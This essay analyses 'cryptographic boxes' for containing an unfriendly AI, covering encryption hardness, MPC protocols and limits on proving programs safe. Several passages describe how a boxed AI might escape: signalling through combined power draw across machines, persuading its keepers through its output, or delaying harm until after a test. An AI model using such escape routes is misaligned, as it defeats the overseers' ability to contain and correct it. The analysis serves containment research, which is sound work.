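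If the computational assumption were false, the AI would still need to use its knowledge of the encryption to control something physical in order to escape. For instance, it might choose encrypted values that make the processor give off a useful pattern of heat or radiation. The proof would no longer rule this out.

### From asymptotic statements to key sizes

The LWE assumption is asymptotic. It describes what happens as keys grow without limit, so it could be true even if every key ever used were easy to break. Operators need a concrete statement, for example that no attack of at most t steps on a key of a given size succeeds with probability greater than ε. Cryptographers can't prove statements like this. They estimate how much computation the best attack they know would take and choose a key size that makes it infeasible. If that attack takes about 2ᵏ operations, they say the scheme has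 k bits of security.

A security level of 128 bits is enough against an attacker whose only advantage is speed. A computer running at 10¹⁸ operations per second performs about 2⁸⁵ in a year. A billion such computers would perform about 2¹¹⁵, which is roughly one ten-thousandth of 2¹²⁸. A boxed AI that runs for two hours at a billion steps per second has only about 2⁴³ steps. But a better algorithm could remove the margin. If it halved the exponent from 128 to 64, one of the fast computers would finish the attack in 18 seconds.

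Whether larger keys would then help depends on how the number of steps in the new attack grows with the key length n. Suppose for illustration that the old attack took 2ⁿ steps.

- If the new attack takes 2ⁿᐟ² steps, doubling the key length restores the old level of security.
- If it takes n to the power log₂ n steps, 128 bits of security require n to be about 2,500, and 256 bits require 65,536. Theorists call such an attack quasi-polynomial.
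- If it takes n³ steps, 128 bits of security require n to be about seven trillion, which makes the scheme useless.

Christiano's box could survive an attack of the first type by using longer keys and running more slowly. But the operators would have to choose the longer keys before starting the AI, and therefore before anyone had found the attack.

### Assumptions that failed or wavered

Cryptographers proposed SIDH, a method for agreeing on a secret key, in 2011. It relies on maps between elliptic curves and was meant to withstand quantum computers. SIKE, an encryption scheme that uses SIDH, was a candidate in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for new encryption standards. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke SIKE in less than an hour on a single ordinary computer, as Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks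 US government encryption algorithm* reports. The attack runs in polynomial time, so longer keys could not make the scheme secure.

Castryck and Decru's main tool for breaking SIDH was a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in work unrelated to cryptography. The theorem was fourteen years old when SIDH appeared, and it took another eleven years for anyone to apply it to SIDH. An attacker who knew all of published mathematics, and could quickly see which parts were relevant to a problem, might have needed far less time.

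In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Experts took eight days to find the error, and Chen then withdrew the claim. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that Gentry felt more optimistic because the error meant there was still no viable attack, while Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, said researchers weren't yet sure whether the error could be repaired. Tal Rabin of the University of Pennsylvania said assumptions are in some ways "a social belief system", in which trust in a scheme grows the longer it goes unbroken.

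### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Neither affected any system in use.

The more serious attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that relies on a different lattice problem from LWE. HAWK was a candidate in another NIST competition and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that roughly halves the effective key length. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key length would restore HAWK's security,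 but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and Mythos attacked a version with seven. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. At first the model made no serious attempt, saying that existing work could not be improved. It found the attack within a week of being told to look for new ideas, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

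The post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, calls the AES result a modest improvement but takes the HAWK result much more seriously. It notes that the HAWK attack, like the one on SIDH, needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. The HAWK attack is direct evidence for the 2010 objection, because an AI well short of superintelligence found in 60 hours what two years of human review had missed.

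The same post argues that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption, even the one behind RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. It says secret-key ciphers will probably resist attack better because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. If AI systems broke every public-key scheme but not the secret-key ciphers, that would suggest the real world is Minicrypt. Ordinary encrypted storage would then still be possible, but Christiano's box would not.

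The theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems behind two American standards followed four months later. Unreleased Claude models had found it, and Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reported that a formalization of the main claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, had also been published. The panel of cryptographers that reviewed the results gave its view in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the variants of LWE with extra algebraic structure, in quasi-polynomial time.

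Against the keys people use, the attack is far slower than older attacks. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest keys in the two standards. The speedup appears as the degree of the underlying algebraic structure grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the attack needs extremely large ones. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, and says a key question is whether they will make the standards easier to break. One independent reviewer told NPR that the result was theoretically surprising (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

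CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time to solve. The conjecture was stronger than P ≠ NP, so P may still differ from NP, but theorists had relied on it for many years.

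Anthropic reported that the same work found no improved attack, for either quantum or ordinary computers, on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography are the only thing that would make people trust it more. A failed attempt by these models is stronger evidence of security than a failed human attempt, because the models would have been more likely to find an attack if one existed. It is weaker evidence of security against a much more capable system, which would be more likely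 to find an attack that the models missed.

### What this means for the box

The most efficient FHE schemes use structured lattices. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the result affects the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS but not GSW, a very inefficient scheme that relies on plain LWE. Buterin is not an academic cryptographer, but this division is consistent with the problem each scheme relies on. FHE schemes also commonly use degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, well above those in the standards, so CIRG's cost estimate does not automatically apply to them, although the attack may well be just as impractical against them.

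An AI in Christiano's box could not carry out a quantum attack itself. Christiano pointed out that the box runs on a classical computer, and that even on a quantum computer, the measurements made during encrypted evaluation would destroy any quantum computation the AI attempted. But he wanted a guarantee that covered every observer in the physical universe, and some may one day have large quantum computers, so the problem the encryption relies on must also be hard for quantum algorithms.

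The cautious choice would be a scheme that relies on plain LWE, with keys much longer than needed to resist the best known attack. Both precautions would worsen an already severe slowdown. CIRG recommends that ordinary users combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and the operators of a box could similarly encrypt the AI under one FHE scheme and run the whole encrypted computation inside another. An attacker would then have to break both. However, the slowdowns would multiply, so two schemes that each made the AI 1,000 times slower would together make it a million times slower. Nearly all known FHE schemes also rely on lattices or closely related problems, so a single discovery might break both layers. One of the readers who preferred an ordinary sandbox similarly warned in 2010 that an AI facing several layers might find a flaw in each.

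## Containment proofs without computational assumptions

In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano conjectured that unconditional boxes might arrive before a proof of P ≠ NP. His conjecture relies on the builders' control of the AI's code. Cryptographers ordinarily have to allow for an attacker running any program on any computer, but the builders of a box decide how long the AI runs, how much memory it has and what information it gets.

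Christiano did not say how a proof would use this control. The builders could conceivably restrict the AI to a kind of computation whose limits have been proved. For instance, it has been proved without computational assumptions that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many gates to determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. But a program weak enough for such theorems to apply would hardly be a superintelligence. The encryption must also be secure against outside observers, whose code the builders do not control.

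Cryptographers have found unconditional methods that work for any code. These methods split the AI among several machines so that no single machine has any information about it, much as a one-time pad hides a message.

### The one-time pad

In a one-time pad, c is the XOR of a secret bit s and a random key bit k, so it is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever s is. If an observer believes, before seeing c, that s is 1 with probability p, Bayes' rule gives

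P(s = 1 | c = 1) = P(c = 1 | s = 1) × P(s = 1) / P(c = 1) = (1/2 × p) / (1/2) = p.

The calculation for c = 0 is the same, so seeing c does not change the observer's belief.

A longer message needs a fresh key bit for each of its bits. If the sender uses the same key for two messages, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key and reveals where the messages differ. A key shorter than the message can't give perfect secrecy either, because there would be fewer possible keys than possible messages. A ciphertext could then decrypt to only some of the messages, and the observer could rule out the rest. One participant in the 2010 discussion cited the one-time pad as proof that unbreakable schemes exist, but added that nobody knew whether secure schemes could exist without a shared source of randomness.

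The pad also works for numbers. If k is a random number from 0 to 6, then s + k modulo 7 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, whatever s is. But the pad only hides data, and a box also has to compute on the hidden data.

### A quantum scheme that leaked

On 31 December 2023 Terrisse published *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*. The plan used a fully homomorphic encryption scheme by Min Liang that seemed to provide perfect secrecy while slowing computation by at most a factor of three, though only on a quantum computer. Terrisse intended to write the box in a quantum assembly language and to verify the secrecy proof with Coq, a program that checks proofs.

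Liang's scheme extends the one-time pad to qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. For each qubit, two random key bits determine whether the sender applies each of two scrambling operations. To evaluate a gate, the computer applies a version of it adapted to the key, so that decrypting with the same key gives the right result.

About four months later, Terrisse reported in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that the scheme leaks. The CNOT gate flips a target bit if a control bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing. Because the key stays the same, the encrypted target changes exactly when the real one does. Suppose the control bit is 1, the target is 0 and the key flips both, so the ciphertext reads 0, 1. After the gate, the real bits are 1, 1 and the ciphertext reads 0, 0. The encrypted target has changed from 1 to 0, so whoever runs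 the computer can tell that the control bit was 1.

The same flaw would reveal how a whole program behaves. If a program returns to its starting state every three steps on one input and every two steps on another, the ciphertext repeats every three steps on the first input and every two on the second. An observer could tell, for example, whether a boxed AI was stuck in a loop.

Terrisse's partial repair changes the key at every gate, so the same data can have different ciphertexts at different times. One party updates the key while another updates the ciphertext, and the two must not communicate. This works for the Clifford gates, which include CNOT but cannot express every computation. Adding the T gate would make every computation possible, but Terrisse proved that this method cannot evaluate the T gate without spare qubits. Terrisse wrote to Liang about the flaw and got no answer, but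 the CNOT example is easy to check by hand.

### Why a single machine is not enough

Nine years before Terrisse's plan, Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014) proved that deterministic fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security needs exponential overhead, even with quantum computers. A scheme that promised perfect secrecy at a threefold slowdown therefore had to fail or avoid one of the theorem's conditions.

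Suppose an ordinary computer holds a table of N bits, receives an encrypted index i, and sends back a reply that the key holder decrypts to get the i-th bit. Perfect secrecy means the encrypted index could stand for any index, so for each position j there is some key under which it means j. Decrypting the same reply with that key must give the j-th bit. Someone who tried every key could therefore read the whole table from the reply, so the reply must be at least N bits long. A 30-bit index can point into a table of about a billion bits, so the reply would need about a billion bits too.

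This argument assumes that the scheme works for every table. A box only has to run one fixed interpreter, so the argument might not apply to a scheme built for that interpreter alone. Such a scheme could not work gate by gate, as the known schemes do, because XOR and AND gates are enough to look up a bit in any table. If Christiano's conjecture holds for a single machine, proving it will require a different kind of scheme.

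Other results concern the secrets of the party doing the computing. *Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Hu, Ouyang and Tomamichel, 2023) gives the example of an accountant who wants to hide her methods from a client who wants to hide his income. Without computational assumptions, they cannot both have full privacy, even with quantum computers. This limit matters less for a box because its interpreter is public.

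Trostle's *Information-Theoretic Homomorphic Encryption and 2-Party Computation* relaxes perfect secrecy slightly. In a toy example with two encrypted bits, the server learns about 0.11 of the 2 bits, and the leak shrinks towards zero as the numbers in the scheme get larger. The server can add ciphertexts by itself, but for each multiplication it must send both numbers back to the client, which decrypts them, multiplies them and encrypts the product. In a box, the client would be the operators' device, which would handle the AI's working data unencrypted at every AND gate. Trostle's alternative is for the server to compute a result for every possible combination of products, but even 40 AND gates would require 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, results.

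Using two machines helps a little. Terrisse considered giving the key to one machine and the ciphertext to another. If each machine XORs two of its own bits, XORing the two results gives the XOR of the secret bits. The same method fails for AND. For example, the bits 1 and 0, encrypted with the keys 0 and 1, have the ciphertexts 1 and 1. The AND of the ciphertexts is 1 and the AND of the keys is 0, so the result decrypts to 1, although 1 AND 0 is 0. Terrisse had a computer try every pair of two-bit functions the machines might apply, and the search found only computations that XOR gates can do. A theorem Terrisse later cited confirms that two parties who start with one bit each cannot compute AND with perfect privacy.

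The operators could make the two-machine design work by giving the machines matching random numbers for each AND gate in advance, a technique Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. They would have to prepare these numbers for every AND gate in the AI's run. If the operators add a third machine, the machines can produce all the randomness they need themselves.

### Sharing a secret among three parties

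The two unconditional protocols for secure multi-party computation (MPC) date from 1988. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published one, and David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård the other. Both split secrets using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

In this example, the secret is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 7. The dealer, who knows the secret, picks a random slope, say 2, and forms the line f(x) = 3 + 2x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Alice receives f(1) = 5, Bob receives f(2) = 7, which is 0 modulo 7, and Charlie receives f(3) = 9, which is 2 modulo 7.

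Alice's share alone gives her no information about the secret. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 5, a secret of 1 would mean a slope of 4, and so on. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. The slope acts as the key of a one-time pad. But any two parties can recover the line. Alice and Bob, for example, can compute the secret as f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2) = 10, which is 3 modulo 7.

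The dealer now shares a second secret, 2, using the line 2 + 4x. The shares are 6, 3 and 0. To add the secrets, each party adds its two shares, which gives 4, 3 and 2. These are points on the line 5 + 6x, whose value at 0 is 5, the sum of the secrets. The parties do not need to exchange any messages.

Multiplying the shares gives 2, 0 and 0. The product of two lines is a quadratic, h, and three points are enough to find its value at 0:

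h(0) = 3h(1) − 3h(2) + h(3) = 6 − 0 + 0 = 6.

This is the product of 3 and 2. If the parties multiplied again right away, the polynomial's degree would rise to 3 or more, and three points would no longer determine it. They first need to replace the quadratic with a line that has the same value at 0, without anyone learning that value.

Terrisse describes a version of the protocol by Chaum and colleagues that does this with a random mask. Each party picks a random quadratic and a random line that have the same value at 0, and gives every party a point on each. The parties add up the points they receive to get shares of a quadratic mask and a linear mask. These masks also have the same value at 0, which nobody knows. In the example below, it is 4.

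| Modulo 7 | Alice (x = 1) | Bob (x = 2) | Charlie (x = 3) | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the shares | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Quadratic mask, 4 + x + 3x² | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Product plus quadratic mask, which the parties reveal | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Linear mask, 4 + 5x | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Revealed value 3 minus linear mask | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The parties learn that the product plus the mask is 3. Since the mask could be any number from 0 to 6, they learn nothing about the product. Each party then subtracts its point on the linear mask from 3. The results are 1, 3 and 5, which lie on the line 6 + 2x, so the parties now hold ordinary shares of 6 and can continue the computation.

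For programs made of bits, Terrisse uses a number system with four elements, in which adding two bits is XOR and multiplying them is AND. The protocol can therefore run any computation of fixed length, and each gate takes only a constant number of operations. The number system needs at least four elements because the secret is at x = 0 and each of the three parties needs its own value of x.

### How many parties may misbehave

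The protocol above assumes that the parties are honest but curious, meaning they follow the instructions but may try to learn what they can from the messages they see. With n parties, the dealer can use polynomials of degree t instead of lines, so that any t parties together learn nothing about the secret and any t + 1 can recover it. Multiplication produces a polynomial of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 points to determine, so t must be less than n/2.

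Cheating parties are harder to deal with because they can lie about their shares. Suppose Charlie claims that his share of the secret 3 is 4 instead of 2. Alice and Bob's points give the secret 3, Bob and Charlie's give 6, and Alice and Charlie's give 2. Everyone can see that somebody is lying, but they can't tell who. A fourth party with the share f(4) = 4 would expose Charlie, because the other three points lie on one line and no other line passes through three of the four points. In general, correcting t false shares takes at least 3t + 1 parties. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that MPC among n parties can tolerate fewer than n/3 cheaters.

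| Parties | Most that may be curious | Most that may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

In 1989 Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or raised the limit on cheating parties to just under half of all parties. Their protocol also needs a channel on which everyone hears the same message, and it has a tiny probability of error.

These limits apply to the number of corrupt parties and do not guarantee that the parties are independent. If each of three parties independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least two are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400. With seven parties, the probability that at least four are corrupt is about 1 in 3 million. A bug shared by all the machines, or a government with power over all the parties, could easily be more likely than either of these outcomes.

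### Terrisse's proposal of 2026

In Terrisse's proposal of July 2026, a dealer splits the dangerous program into secret shares for Alice, Bob and Charlie. They run a public interpreter on their shares and return shares of the output, which the dealer combines. None of the three learns anything about the program except upper limits on its size and running time, which the dealer can set very high by adding padding. Terrisse announced the idea in a comment under Christiano's post and argued that MPC was orders of magnitude faster than FHE because it has no noise to remove and needs no bootstrapping.

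Terrisse tested the method on cellular automata, grids of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Rule 60, a one-dimensional automaton that uses only XOR, ran at about 133,000 steps per second on 256 cells. Rule 110, which also uses AND and can carry out any computation, ran at about 4,000. The largest test used a pattern called Breeder 1 in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that can also carry out any computation. Each step took about one second, three times as long as without the protocol.

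This demonstration shows that the arithmetic takes little computation, but it leaves out communication delays. All three parties were lists in one computer's memory, whereas Terrisse recommends keeping the real machines at least a kilometre apart. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and the parties have to exchange messages at every layer of AND gates, although they can prepare the masks in advance and handle all the gates in a layer at once. If an AI needs two hours at a billion steps per second, and each step needs only one layer of AND gates, signal delays alone would stretch the run to about nine months, more than 3,000 times as long.

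More parties can reduce the number of exchanges. With nine parties holding points on lines, three layers of multiplication give a polynomial of degree 8, which nine points are still enough to determine. The delays would also slow neural networks less than step-by-step programs, because neural networks do many multiplications in parallel, but the machines would then have to exchange a lot of data. According to *Auditor in a box*, a post about replacing human intermediaries with a trusted AI model, MPC's computation and communication overhead can be prohibitive in practice.

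The Game of Life is also an unusually favourable example. Its simplest implementation updates every cell at every step, so hiding which cells matter adds no computation. An ordinary program saves time by reading only the memory it needs, but the basic protocol, like FHE, removes this saving. Terrisse's constant factor compares a protected circuit with the same circuit unprotected, so it excludes the overhead of turning a program into a circuit.

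The proposal leaves open what to do with the output. Combining the final shares gives the dealer the AI's readable output, and the secrecy theorem does not cover what happens next. A reader of the 2023 plan suggested that 2¹⁶ bits might be too few for an AI to talk someone into releasing it. Terrisse answered that this was 8,192 characters, more than enough for persuasion, and expected even 256 bits to be too many if people examined them closely. The parties could instead run Christiano's arbiter inside the protocol and reveal only its one-bit verdict. MPC suits this well because it has no master key, so a curious keeper could not open a rejected output without another party's help.

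While working on Liang's scheme, Terrisse worried that an efficient, perfectly secret box would help people hide the training of a superintelligence on rented computers. A fast MPC system raises the same concern, although it requires several providers that do not share data with each other.

### Whether the program can affect the world

Terrisse's inference that the program cannot blow up Alice's computer is sound for anything that depends on her machine alone. Each possible history of her machine has the same probability whichever program is run, so no program can make an explosion more likely than another program would. The same is true of Bob's and Charlie's machines.

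However, an event that depends on both machines can still depend on the program, because Alice's and Bob's shares together determine the program.

For example, suppose a secret bit is encrypted with a one-time pad, with the key bit on one machine and the ciphertext bit on another, and each machine draws one extra watt when its bit is 1. Each machine is equally likely to draw the extra watt or not, whatever the secret is, so a meter on either machine alone would reveal nothing. Together, the machines draw either 0 or 2 extra watts if the secret is 0, because the bits are equal, and exactly 1 if the secret is 1, because the bits differ. A meter on a shared power line would therefore reveal the secret.

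An AI could use this effect without breaking any code or knowing any of the random numbers. In this simplified model, if it set a million bits of its memory to 1, the total extra power would stay at exactly a million watts. If it set them to 0, the total would typically vary by about a thousand watts each time the machines changed the random keys. The AI could send a message by alternating between these settings. Real circuits leak far less power per bit and in more complicated ways, but the secrecy theorem would no longer rule out such a signal.

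The inference therefore needs the physical premise that nothing outside the protocol responds to the combined state of two or more machines. The premise must also hold for Alice's own computer, since heat or radio waves from Bob's machine could reach it. Separating the machines guarantees this only briefly. A signal can travel a kilometre in 3.3 microseconds, and after about a fifteenth of a second, signals from all three machines could have reached every point on the Earth's surface. For a run that lasts for hours, the premise holds only if the signals are too weak to matter.

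Terrisse treats this as an engineering problem. The post cites confirmed reports of hidden signals crossing 87.5 metres and suspected ranges of several hundred metres. Its suggested precautions include disconnecting the machines from other networks, putting each in a metal cage that blocks electromagnetic fields, jamming stray signals and building underground. Terrisse adds that researchers have got signals out of disconnected computers even through such cages, and that a kilometre of distance may not be enough. Wartime one-time pad machines also gave off signals that revealed the messages.

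Encryption tolerates leaks much better than multi-party computation (MPC), because only the device with the secret key has to be kept from leaking. With MPC, two machines that broadcast their memories would reveal the whole program. The operators have to protect every machine for the entire run, and the machines are as large as the AI requires.

### What replaces the hardness assumption

| | Christiano's box with FHE | MPC with three parties |
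|---|---|---|
| Unproved mathematics | LWE is hard, and usually circular security | None |
| People | The key holder does not misuse the key | No two parties ever combine their shares, and all three follow the protocol |
| Hardware that must not leak | The device that holds the key | All three machines and the channels between them |
| Randomness | For creating keys and encrypting | For every party, with fresh masks for each AND gate |

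The trust premise has no time limit. If Alice and Bob keep records of their shares, they can combine them years later, so somebody has to make sure they erase everything. They may also have a strong motive to collude if they believe the output could make them rich. That motive can arise without any message from the AI, because the parties can work out for themselves what a superintelligence might be worth. The dealer must be trustworthy too, because he or she holds the whole program at the start.

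Operators can make the replacement premises more likely to hold by adding parties, choosing them from rival countries, improving the shielding and measuring what the machines emit. They can't do the same for a hardness assumption, because nothing they do will make LWE hard if it is easy. However, inspectors can only measure the kinds of emission they think of, and a superintelligence might know of others. The physical premise therefore brings back part of the need to outthink the AI, which Christiano hoped to avoid.

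The operators could also combine the two methods by running the AI under FHE and using MPC only to share the decryption key. Security would then not depend on preventing leaks from the evaluating computer, no single person could decrypt the output, and the parties would have to protect only the small computation that uses the key. *FHE can't save us* similarly presents MPC as a remedy for the concentration of power in whoever controls a boxed AI, but counts it as overhead on top of encryption that is already too slow. The combined design would also depend again on the assumption that LWE is hard.

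## Whether a program can be proved friendly at all

Both kinds of box can hide an AI from the world, but Christiano's scheme also needs an arbiter that can recognize a friendly successor program. No algorithm can correctly sort all programs into friendly and unfriendly ones, even with unlimited time and memory. This result comes from computability theory, and its proof uses no computational assumption. But it does not apply to an arbiter that only has to recognize some of the friendly programs.

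### Running a computation and then doing harm

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever on that input. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own code. If D predicts that it halts, G runs forever. Otherwise, G halts. When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

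*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this result to safety. Its program HaltHarm takes another program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, harms people. It therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. A test that correctly predicted harm for every program and input could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. This is a reduction like the ones in cryptography, except that Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable, while nobody has proved that LWE is hard.

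Even when a program is short and easy to read, nobody may be able to tell whether it is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a forbidden safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have no proof. A similar program could look for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof presented in November 2026 is correct, that program was always safe, but nobody could have certified it earlier.

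Even tiny programs can take an extremely long time to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with six internal states, found by Pavel Kropitz in 2010, which halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A program that ran this machine and then harmed people would count as harmful, although no physical computer could run long enough to reach the harm. The theorem sets no time limit on harm, so its standard of safety is stricter than the operators of a real box need.

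Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not apply to the boxes described so far. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy has to predict what the program will do, but an encrypted box treats all programs alike and so needs no predictions. In Christiano's scheme, only the arbiter has to judge programs.

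### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 characters, which a computer can easily check.

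Friendliness depends on what a program does, so the theorem applies to it. Let Z be a program that runs forever without doing anything. Z is either friendly or unfriendly under any specification of friendliness.

- If Z counts as friendly, take any unfriendly program B. Consider a program that silently runs T on I and, if T halts, behaves like B. It behaves like Z if T never halts, so it is friendly exactly when T never halts.
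- If Z counts as unfriendly, perhaps because friendliness requires helping people, take any friendly program F. A program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like F is friendly exactly when T halts.

A perfect friendliness test would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The argument works for any specification, so a better theory of human values would not avoid it. Faster computers or a proof that P equals NP would not avoid it either.

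But Rice's theorem only rules out a test that gives a correct verdict on every program. It allows a test that gives no verdict on some programs and a correct verdict on the rest. Christiano's arbiter can be such a test, because it can reject every program it cannot verify. The theorem implies that the arbiter cannot verify every friendly program, but some of those it can verify may still be useful.

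### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks whether a gatekeeper could at least demand a certificate for each program. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Both accept only certificates that a machine can check in finite time, though finding a certificate may take arbitrarily long. He considers three requirements separately:

| Requirement | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can they confirm every case of compliance? |
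|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The number of steps before a program takes a forbidden action certifies the violation, because the gatekeeper can run the program for that many steps and check. But some safe programs have no certificate of safety that the gatekeeper can check. If they all had one, someone could find out whether a program T halts on input I by running T on I while searching for a certificate that "run T on I, then take the forbidden action" is safe. Either T would halt or the search would find a certificate, so this method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible in general.

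Secrecy is harder because even a violation may leave no finite evidence. For example, a program might publish a 0 at once if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first runs T on I and publishes a 0 only if T halts. The program reveals the secret exactly when T never halts, but an observer who sees no 0 can never be sure that it isn't just late. The third requirement has a similar problem, because at any moment an endless wait looks the same as a long one, and a thousand answered requests don't guarantee that the next will be answered.

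A box has to meet a similar secrecy requirement, but fully homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation meet it by changing how a program runs, so nobody has to inspect the program.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour for every program that satisfies it exactly when a finite record is always enough to establish compliance and nothing later can undo it. "Publish a signed statement before acting" is one such requirement. A specification of friendliness would presumably include permanent prohibitions, so certificates could confirm it for some of the programs that satisfy it but not all.

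He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would then open the safe and be unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never does anything, so it is safe but uncertified. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was 938 to 949 characters longer than its checker. No checker approved the program written against it, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. The gatekeeper loses nothing by rejecting such a program, since the program has no use.

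### Checking with a time limit

If every program has to stop after T steps, a gatekeeper can check all three requirements by running the program for T steps (for the third, on a fixed number of requests). Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong, so a checker that is right about this program has to take T steps, up to a constant factor.

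Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker can decide any question about how their programs behave. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps it must repeat one. But a program with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against programs written to defeat it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven were wrong every time. One ran the program for half the time limit, and another searched the code for the forbidden instruction. The crudest ones either always gave the same verdict or flipped a coin.

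Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of these opened the safe within a few steps. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs but missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. With 32 steps, it missed 0.2 percent of the longest unsafe programs, and with 128 steps it missed none at any length. These error rates exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify as safe or unsafe, which may include the hardest cases.

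However long the secrecy test ran, it wrongly rejected up to 0.37 percent of the compliant programs. Pérez-Acle examined the errors that remained after 1,024 and 4,096 steps. All of them came from programs that published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so at any cut-off one output was longer than the other.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is rare among ordinary programs but certain among programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. A boxed superintelligence could write such programs, for instance by delaying the harm until after the test. Low error rates on random programs therefore give little assurance about tests of its output. A gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't prove safe in time is still secure, although it may reject a great deal.

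### Programs built to be proved

A gatekeeper can use a checkable list instead of judging every program. The list must include every program the gatekeeper has to admit and exclude every program it has to refuse, but it may include or omit any other safe program. Pérez-Acle gives a current example, the Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs, known as eBPF, which admits only programs it can prove safe.

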